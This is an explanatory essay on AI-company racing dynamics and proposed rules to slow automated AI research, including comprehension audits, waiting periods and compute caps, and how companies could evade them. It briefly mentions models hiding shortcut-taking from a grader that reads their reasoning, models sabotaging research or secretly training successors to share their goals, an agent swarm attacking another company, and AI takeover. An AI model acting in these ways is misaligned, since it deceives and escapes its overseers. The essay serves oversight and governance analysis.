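Suppose one company is three months ahead of its only rival, measured by how long the rival would need to reach the same point. The leader adopts a comprehension requirement and the rival doesn't. If the leader now moves at half the rival's speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the rival catches up in six months. At a third of the rival's speed, the lead lasts four and a half months. In general, it lasts

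lead / (1 − leader's speed as a share of the rival's)

The next table applies this illustration to the Amdahl's law example, in which people do 5% of the work without a rule, 10% under a lighter rule and 25% under a stricter one.

| Rule | Speed of AI compared with people | Leader's speed compared with the rival's | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 2 times | 95% | 5.5 years |
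| Stricter | 2 times | 84% | 19 months |
| Lighter | 20 times | 67% | 9 months |
| Lighter | Unlimited | 50% | 6 months |
| Stricter | 20 times | 34% | 4.5 months |

The pressure to drop even the lighter rule would therefore be greatest when AI was doing the most research and people had the most to understand. The table also assumes that both speeds stay constant. If the rival's research accelerates while the leader's doesn't, the rival will catch up sooner.

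According to The Information, many researchers expect that the first company to reach "takeoff", the point at which AI greatly accelerates AI research, will be very difficult to catch. A manager who believes this will think a delay of a few months could leave their company permanently behind. The belief may be wrong, since a shortage of computing power or data could keep the first company from pulling away, but it can still affect decisions.

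On the other hand, a leading company can use some of its lead to slow down. After four months at half speed, the company in the example would still be a month ahead. It could require full understanding of the changes in one important generation of models and then relax the rule. This would not permanently slow an intelligence explosion, but it could let people study the first models capable of doing most of the research. The second-placed company doesn't have this option, because any delay puts it further behind.

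Anthropic reasons similarly about pauses. It says one company could pause immediately, but this would mainly change which company was in front, and everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. It expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September 2026 the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow, as NPR reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A company's wish for everyone to slow down is consistent with its refusal to do so alone.

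### The race to the precipice

The best-known formal model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner that takes no care is certain to cause one.

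Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team can take a level of care equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, it can take a care level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to cut its own care to just under 0.2, for an expected value of just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.2. The second team therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader, but it would gain if the leader took any more care.

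The table shows the model's results when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A team that gives up all care then gains as much as it would by moving from the lowest capability to the highest. The percentages illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Number of teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows every team's capability |
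|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals make a disaster more likely, because the gap between the best team and the next best tends to shrink as more teams join. Knowing about rivals' progress also makes a disaster more likely, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found surprising. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether taking fewer precautions would win the race or only make its victory more dangerous. Teams that know they are almost tied have a clear reason to drop nearly all their precautions.

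The danger also depends on how much a team gains by skipping precautions compared with being more skilled. If the range of capability is half as wide, the chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams that know each other's positions rises from 67% to 83%. Faster AI could similarly increase the advantage of skipping review under a comprehension requirement. If the requirement slows a company by 5%, the better researchers will probably win anyway. If it halves the company's speed, a mediocre company that skips review can beat an excellent one that completes it.

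AI companies know something about each other's progress from released models, but they hide much of the rest, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun to share their pretraining loss, which tracks how well their models predict text before later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record in November 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's figures on December 4, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that companies rarely share such data.

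In the model, this exchange would make the race more dangerous. But Pachocki published the data as part of a proposal that companies set common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their AI models well enough. The teams in the model can't make such an agreement, because each chooses its level of care once and can't offer to be careful if the others are. Companies that do make one need to know about each other's progress to tell whether everyone is keeping to it. The model is therefore a better guide to what happens without an agreement than to whether companies should share information.

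### When understanding helps a company compete

In the race model, review also only slows a company down, but reviewers sometimes save time by finding errors. Suppose the rival in the two-company example reviews nothing and wastes a tenth of its work on changes that don't do what they seemed to do. Its useful speed falls to 90%. A leader at 95% under the lighter rule would then increase its lead, even though the rival appears busier. A leader at half speed would still lose its lead, but in seven and a half months instead of six.

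A single bad error can waste much more time. If a hidden bug forces the rival to repeat a three-month training run, the leader's advantage doubles. Errors may also become more common as agents build on work that nobody has checked. A company could therefore be faster with the rule than without it, particularly while following the rule takes little time. If the rule halves a company's speed, the company keeps pace with its rival only if unreviewed errors waste half of the rival's work.

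Managers may still underestimate this benefit. They can see a queue of changes waiting for review every day, but they may never learn that a change nobody understood caused a failed experiment or a disappointing model. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the share of changes that engineers had to undo didn't rise as human review fell. A manager who saw this would probably conclude that the missing reviews had been unnecessary. The figures might look even better in AI research, where a bug can improve a score.

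Selsam describes AI research as largely a well-defined game in which researchers try to improve a few proxy metrics, and he says most improvements in those metrics have led to much more powerful models. If he is right, a company can make its models much more powerful by keeping whatever changes raise the metrics, even if it doesn't understand them. People who want the company to understand the changes too will have to give it a reason other than higher scores.

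Customers give a company some reason to understand how its models are trained. A business that depends on a model will care about outages and unpredictable behavior, and could move to a competitor. But customers can't see how well the company understood the training recipe, so they can reward understanding only when it makes a difference they notice. The company would also suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Even a completely selfish company would want to avoid one, but it would weigh only its own losses, while gaining most of the profit from winning the race.

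Staff can judge this better, because they know whether their colleagues can explain what they are building. Some might leave a company where nobody can, or prefer to join one that gives them time to learn. Others might find the reading tedious and choose a company that doesn't require it. Selsam says researchers are losing the will to own the work, as well as the ability, which suggests that a company can't count on them to defend the rule.

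### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also spread good practice. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt published safety methods and copy responsible practices to avoid losing talented people. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

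The mechanism is plausible, since a small number of companies compete for the same researchers. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and becoming interested in a practice falls well short of adopting it. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. He acknowledges that a company has the most influence on others when it is in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

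Events in the autumn of 2026 provide a partial test. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said his company would grant "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four organizations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot program as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise, and many AI safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short.

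Before that criticism, Bodkin and colleagues took the two companies' commitments as a sign that AI companies also face competitive pressure to be safer. The pressure does seem to have been strong enough for a second company to adopt the idea within about two months, but the critics say its version was much weaker than the first. It is also hard to know how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI, because OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure the public. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for calling for a slower pace.

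A comprehension requirement would be even easier to copy without enforcing it properly. Outsiders can count evaluators and ask what they may see, but they can't readily tell whether the engineer who approved a change understood it. If two companies announced the same rule, the one that enforced it loosely would keep more of its speed and still get most of the credit, and recruits wouldn't find out until after they had joined.

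Labor-saving practices can spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues advise other teams on how to adopt a process designed to minimize human review. Companies have a financial reason to follow that advice, even if no job candidate mentions it. A race to the top probably works best for practices that are inexpensive, visible and popular with staff, such as publishing a safety method. A strict comprehension requirement has none of these advantages once AI is much faster than people.

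Amodei doesn't rely on example alone either. Anthropic acted alone on only the first of the three steps in his September plan, embedded evaluators. He says the second step, which includes limits on the rate of AI progress, needs industry-wide coordination and, for some measures, government support. He also argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which suggests he doesn't expect competition to make them slow down. Researchers interviewed by Huo (2026) in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* were more critical of the industry, saying that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind.

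### How a rule can weaken without being repealed

A company under pressure can weaken its comprehension requirement without changing the wording. It can gradually redefine what counts as one change, reduce the time reviewers spend on each, and exempt more changes from review.

To illustrate, take the earlier example of 500 reviewers who can understand 2,000 changes a week. The company's agents get better, and managers make a series of adjustments:

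| Adjustment | Reason the company gives | Changes passed each week | Human time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,000 | 5 hours |
| Review related changes in pairs, in the time once spent on one | They concern the same system | 4,000 | 2.5 hours |
| Halve the time for each review | AI explanations have improved | 8,000 | 1.25 hours |
| Exempt the less risky half of changes | Automated checks are enough for these | 16,000 | 38 minutes |

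The company now adopts eight times as many changes with the same reviewers, and can still truthfully say that a responsible person reviews every important one. Each reason could be sound, but a company in a hurry will tend to accept it without checking.

Parts of this have already happened in ordinary software. At the company that doubled its pull requests, human review declined as the volume grew, without anyone having to announce a lower standard.

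A fixed number of human checks can have the same effect. If people at Anthropic continued to read 50 flagged transcripts a week while the number flagged doubled to 200,000, the share they read would fall from one in 2,000 to one in 4,000, even though the company's procedure had not changed. A comprehension requirement that covered "the 500 most important changes each month" would similarly apply to a smaller share of changes as the total grew.

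Exemptions based on risk depend on who assesses the risk and what they can see. The forty-line change that penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts would look minor to anyone judging by its length or test results. To recognize it as risky, someone would have to know that the grader read the model's reasoning, which is what the review was supposed to find out. If an AI system sorts the changes, people may never look at the ones it wrongly considers safe.

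The Claude Code team proposes cutting review until something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to find wasted effort in a product, but small increases in risk are hard to detect. Suppose a team normally has four incidents a quarter and each cut in review raises the rate by 25%. After the first cut, the team should expect five incidents a quarter. But a team whose true rate was still four would have five or more in over a third of quarters by chance, so nobody would have good reason to blame the cut. After four such cuts, the rate would be almost ten a quarter. Managers who compared each quarter only with the one before could miss the trend, but comparing it with the rate before the first cut would probably reveal the increase.

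That method also depends on people noticing incidents. A team can count outages and changes it had to undo, but not the wrong conclusions it still believes. In research, reviewers could therefore lose track of the work for a long time before those counts rose.

Bodkin and colleagues list this kind of erosion among the objections to their own proposal, since companies might gradually weaken the audits to stay ahead. To counter it, they would rely on independent auditors, public reports and, ideally, requirements that bind every competitor. They also believe that company leaders have their own reasons to keep track of what they are building. To check whether they are losing track, leaders could record the hours of human attention given to each change the company adopts. Those hours fall both when explanations improve and when people stop reading, so leaders would also have to test whether the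 people who approved recent changes can explain them without help.

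## Making the requirement hold

Outsiders can collect approvals, review times and comment counts fairly easily, but these don't show whether a company's staff understand its research. Bodkin and colleagues propose better clues, such as how often staff question an agent about its work and how accurately the documentation describes the code. Somebody still has to question the staff, as the auditor did in their fictional case of the tool that could promote a crashed run.

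### How a comprehension audit works

The auditors in Bodkin and colleagues' scheme would ideally come from outside the company but work inside it for months, with access to its code, experiment records and plans. They need roughly the same technical skill as the people they examine. They follow the research as it proceeds and might audit a contribution because it is important or new, or because a team's output has jumped while its review comments have thinned out. They also pick some contributions at random, so that the results reflect the company as a whole.

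Suppose the auditors choose the forty-line change that penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts. They first study the code, test results and decision records without telling the team. If they find good evidence that people understood the work, they can stop and write a short report, unless they chose the contribution at random, in which case they must audit it in full.

Otherwise they notify the team and schedule a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to learn the material from scratch. The company decides who attends, but the auditors can insist on anyone who did a significant part of the work. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the restrictions that follow a failed audit apply until it does.

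The meeting is an oral examination that lasts up to about ninety minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyze them or compose answers. An auditor might ask what the grader reads. If someone answers that it reads the model's output, the auditor can ask whether it also reads the written reasoning, and then how the team knows that the model takes fewer shortcuts and hasn't just stopped mentioning them. These follow-up questions are essential because a team can often describe a design correctly without knowing what the code does. Staff must also say which of their answers rely on something they learned after approving the work, since the audit tests what they understood at the time.

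The auditors then grade the team on the design, the code, the process, the main findings and the analysis of results. The overall grade is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for closing a gap, or a failure. A single critical gap is enough to fail the team.

After a failure, the team has to stop developing the contribution until it shows it has closed the gap. Until then, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution, even internally. If a training run had already used the grader, the company would have to shelve the resulting model. An executive becomes responsible for the repair. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases.

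The team or its managers can appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team a second chance to study. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal, so even a mistaken failure can delay a release.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose that a share p of a company's contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − p, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

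1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail, the chance that 17 audits all miss the problem is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%. The auditors would find at least one failure 99% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers of audits for different failure rates:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
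|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers barely depend on how much the company produces. Seventeen random audits are about as informative for a company with 20,000 contributions a quarter as for one with 200, so auditors could keep up even if agents multiplied the amount of work. The sample must cover the whole company, though, because seventeen audits of one careful team would reveal little about other teams.

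One failure is weak evidence of a serious problem. If only 5% of a company's contributions would fail, 17 audits would still find at least one failure 58% of the time. Three or more failures are stronger evidence, because they would turn up 84% of the time at a failure rate of 25% but only 5% of the time at a rate of 5%. If all 17 contributions pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. If 90 audits find no failures, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

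The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they notice only 60%, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding a failure.

Random audits can reveal that a company understands less and less of its research, but they will rarely catch a particular dangerous change. In a company with 2,000 contributions a quarter, 17 audits give each contribution less than a 1% chance of selection. If a team saves 20 hours by not learning how its contribution works, failing an audit would have to set it back more than 2,300 hours to cancel out that saving on average. Pausing one small project might set the team back less than that, but holding up a new model would set it back far more. The scheme therefore deters teams from skipping this work mostly because it can stop releases.

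### What the audits would cost

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months at a leading company. Two external auditors would work on it full-time, for a total of about 1,000 hours. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in ninety-minute meetings with four staff at each. That excludes training the auditors and giving them access. Failures in the pilot would not stop any releases.

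The estimate also leaves out the time staff need to understand their work, which would be nearly all of the time the requirement takes. The 500 reviewers in the earlier example spend 130,000 hours on review in three months, so the audits would add about 0.1% to that. The audits will hardly slow the company if those reviewers already understand what they approve, but if they have been skimming, they will have to do the reading they skipped, and the time that takes will slow research.

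A larger program would still be affordable. The pilot took about 45 auditor hours per audit, so 90 audits a quarter would take about 4,100 hours, or the work of four pairs of auditors. Finding those auditors would be harder than paying them, because few people outside the leading companies know enough about frontier training to question the people who do it.

### Cramming, captured auditors and scapegoats

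Staff could wait to study a contribution until they learned that auditors had chosen it. Short notice makes this difficult for a large system but not for a small change. Under the middle rule in the earlier table, a team needs about four hours to understand the grader, so a day's notice would give staff enough time to study it. In such cases, auditors would have to look for evidence from the time of approval, such as questions staff had asked the agent. Notes alone would be weak evidence, because an agent can write convincing ones in seconds.

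A team that crams still ends up understanding its work, though late. The greater harm is that cramming makes the sample unrepresentative. If teams learn only the 17 contributions that auditors select, all 17 could pass while nobody understands the rest. Unannounced meetings for small contributions would help but would interrupt people's work.

Auditors may have their own reasons to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the few organizations able to do this work depend on voluntary cooperation from a handful of AI companies, which casts doubt on their independence. The strongest remedy they suggest is a law that requires external audits and doesn't let the company choose the auditor. They would also rotate auditors and have the review board watch for differences in the auditors' standards. The board could ask a second team to grade recordings of past meetings, but a recording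 contains only the questions the first auditors asked, and a lenient auditor can avoid finding failures by not following up. So the board would sometimes need a second team to question the same people again.

Engineers could also be blamed for a pace they didn't set. If managers allow ten minutes for each change, an engineer who can't explain one is hardly at fault. Bodkin and colleagues would make understanding a collective responsibility, ban retaliation and keep failures out of performance reviews. These protections are fair, but they weaken the deterrent for individuals, who would feel pressure mainly through managers who want to release a model. They also can't stop colleagues from knowing whose answers held up the release. Auditors could reduce unfair blame by reporting how much time the company gave the team for review.

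Bodkin and colleagues call their untried grading criteria immature and expect a pilot to change them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access that would make a pilot possible, but neither has committed to testing what its staff understand.

### Waiting periods

Several proposals would slow automated research without anyone having to judge what another person understands. The simplest is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed legally requiring one in November 2026 (quoted in full in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The waiting period would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" and last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors "without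 any human intervention and understanding". A waiting period would slow that process, but it wouldn't require anyone to intervene or understand.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Amodei describes the step as an experiment, not a permanent commitment (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). He has said the delay could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, 2026).

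In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude lead to a system that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days might then delay that system by only 84 days. The same calculation for the legal proposal gives 360 to 540 days.

These are upper limits because they assume no progress during the wait, but the company can keep doing research with its previous model. Suppose each new model does research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, the older model does what the new one would have done in 40 days, so the company loses 20 days. The table extends this example to six generations.

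| Waiting period | Delay if research stops during each wait | Delay if the older model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days |

A more detailed calculation gives similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland, who works at the project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Both estimates rely on the same model, so they aren't independent.

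All these delays are much shorter than the time Amodei hoped to gain. In his September essay, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland's modeling suggests this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

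Häggström considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He calculates a total delay of 84 days over six generations, and suspects that six is too many, which would make the delay even shorter. He also objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do, arguing that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever others do. His arithmetic is correct, and the modeled delay is less than half of his 84 days. His moral argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether one company stopping by itself would prevent it, and Amodei disagrees with him about both. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but sees some value in practicing with a short one. Anthropic could learn, for instance, how its staff classify borderline work before a law depends on those classifications.

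One advantage of waiting periods over a comprehension requirement is that they delay research most when each generation is much better than the last. If each new model did research three times as fast as the last, a 60-day wait would set research back 40 days, but if it were only 10% faster, the wait would set research back about five. In the growth model, by contrast, a comprehension requirement is least likely to prevent an explosion when the feedback is strongest. But a fixed wait can't stop research from accelerating between waits, and it doesn't limit how many changes a company adopts.

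Companies could weaken the rule by splitting large improvements into small ones. Six upgrades of 10% each make a model 77% better, but a rule that covered only jumps of 20% or more would not apply to any of them. The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Building a grader that stops a model from cheating on coding tasks is safety research, but the grader also makes the model a better programmer.

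### Limits on age and computing power

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out stronger measures. One is a longer waiting period, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposed a wait of two to three months. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give everyone else more time to react. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals.

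Another measure would limit how much computing power companies can use to make models more capable. They would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. A regulator would find it hard to distinguish safety research from capability research, so the project would instead require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would then pay for work that benefited its rivals. The project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

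The project also suggests a temporary pause and a ceiling on the risk a company may create, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. The ceiling would let companies move faster when they had good evidence of safety. But like a comprehension audit, it depends on experts' judgment, and the project warns that companies would pressure the assessors.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses a hypothetical company to show how much a cap on computing power could slow research. The company uses 66% of its computing power for capability research. Under a formula credited to Greenblatt, capping that share at 15% would cut the pace of software progress roughly in half if the cap affected only experiments. But AI agents run on the same chips, and if the company's research labor shrank in proportion too, the pace would fall to less than a quarter of its original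 level. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put stronger policies in place.

The case for limiting computing power is stronger if increases in computing power caused much of the recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. A cap would then directly limit a large part of the cause, while a comprehension requirement would affect it only by reducing the number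 of changes the company could adopt.

Caps and age limits also slow research at different times. According to the AI Futures Project, a fixed cap adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, while an age limit slows research more at higher levels of capability. The project would prefer the extra time to come late, when the risks are greater and better AI systems can help with safety research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as age limits or slightly better, and recommend using both if politics allows.

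### Checking the rules and getting around them

Computers can record how a company uses its chips, but not what its staff understand. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log who ran each computing job, what data it used and how much chip time it took. Each company would classify its jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An outside auditor would verify the report. With extra safeguards, Dean and Larsen think they could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

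People would still have to make difficult judgments about what counts as capability research, because it has no sharp boundary. A company could gradually count more of this research under other categories without anyone lying outright. It could also pay another firm to generate training data on computers the rule doesn't cover. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

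Waiting periods need similar records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company can evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. A company could evade a comprehension requirement the same way, because auditors can't select a project they don't know about. Records of computing power would make large hidden projects much harder to run.

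| Rule | What it slows | How outsiders check it | Likely way around it | Safety gain besides extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension requirement with audits | Adoption of changes that staff can't explain | Examine a random sample of teams | Study only the contributions chosen for audit | Staff find some errors and know what they have built |
| Waiting period of 14, 60 or 90 days | Capability research by the newest model | Check which model did which work | Split up improvements, or call the work safety research | The company can test a model before relying on it for research |
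| Nine-month age limit | AI research by any recent model | Check which model did which work | Use unmonitored computers | Models gain the ability to sabotage research later, and the public sees them sooner |
| Cap on computing power | Experiments, training and AI labor | Verify records of computing jobs | Mislabel the work, or pay another firm to do it | Little, unless the company moves the computing power to safety research |

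A cap is probably the easiest of these rules to check, and a comprehension requirement is probably the hardest. But only the comprehension requirement makes staff learn how the company's changes work. A company could obey a waiting period and still spend it adopting changes from its older model without anyone reading them.

More safety research can also reduce risk without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk was lower to begin with, without changing the dates of new capabilities. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which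 nobody has measured. Still, they suggest that days of delay are a poor measure for comparing the rules, since the same delay can reduce risk much more if a company uses it well.

A regulator could also combine the rules by requiring the company to pass a set of audits before a waiting period ends. Staff could use the wait to study the changes that went into the new model. The 500 reviewers in the earlier example could understand 4,000 changes in 14 days or about 17,000 in 60 days. They would have to put off reviewing new work to do this, so the company would also have to limit what its agents produced with the older model to avoid a new backlog at the end of the wait.

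### What existing rules require

The closest thing to a legal duty of understanding is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers the people who oversee high-risk AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't clearly specify how much these people must understand about what a system can and can't do. Article 14 also applies to the finished system, not the research that produced it. A recruiter may need to know when a hiring tool is unreliable, but Article 14 doesn't require an AI company's engineers to explain a new training recipe before they merge it.

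In the United States, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general, as *AISN #83* explains (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord calls for controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary but leaves room for later legislation.

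None of the four layers tests what staff understand. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls, monitoring and board oversight worked as described even if nobody at the company could explain its latest training recipe. The audits could still be a starting point, since they would bring outsiders into the companies. Amodei notes that the accord advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

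Anthropic and OpenAI also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that its auditors check whether a company has management processes, not whether its staff understand their work.

Other industries impose legal duties on individuals. Bodkin and colleagues cite rules for nuclear plant operators, pharmaceutical manufacturers and executives who certify financial statements. These people work with systems whose principles are well understood, unlike the behavior of large AI models. A similar rule for AI could still exempt people from understanding the models' internals, as the audits do. Regulators could license the people who approve important research changes, but would still need audits to check whether those people understood particular changes.
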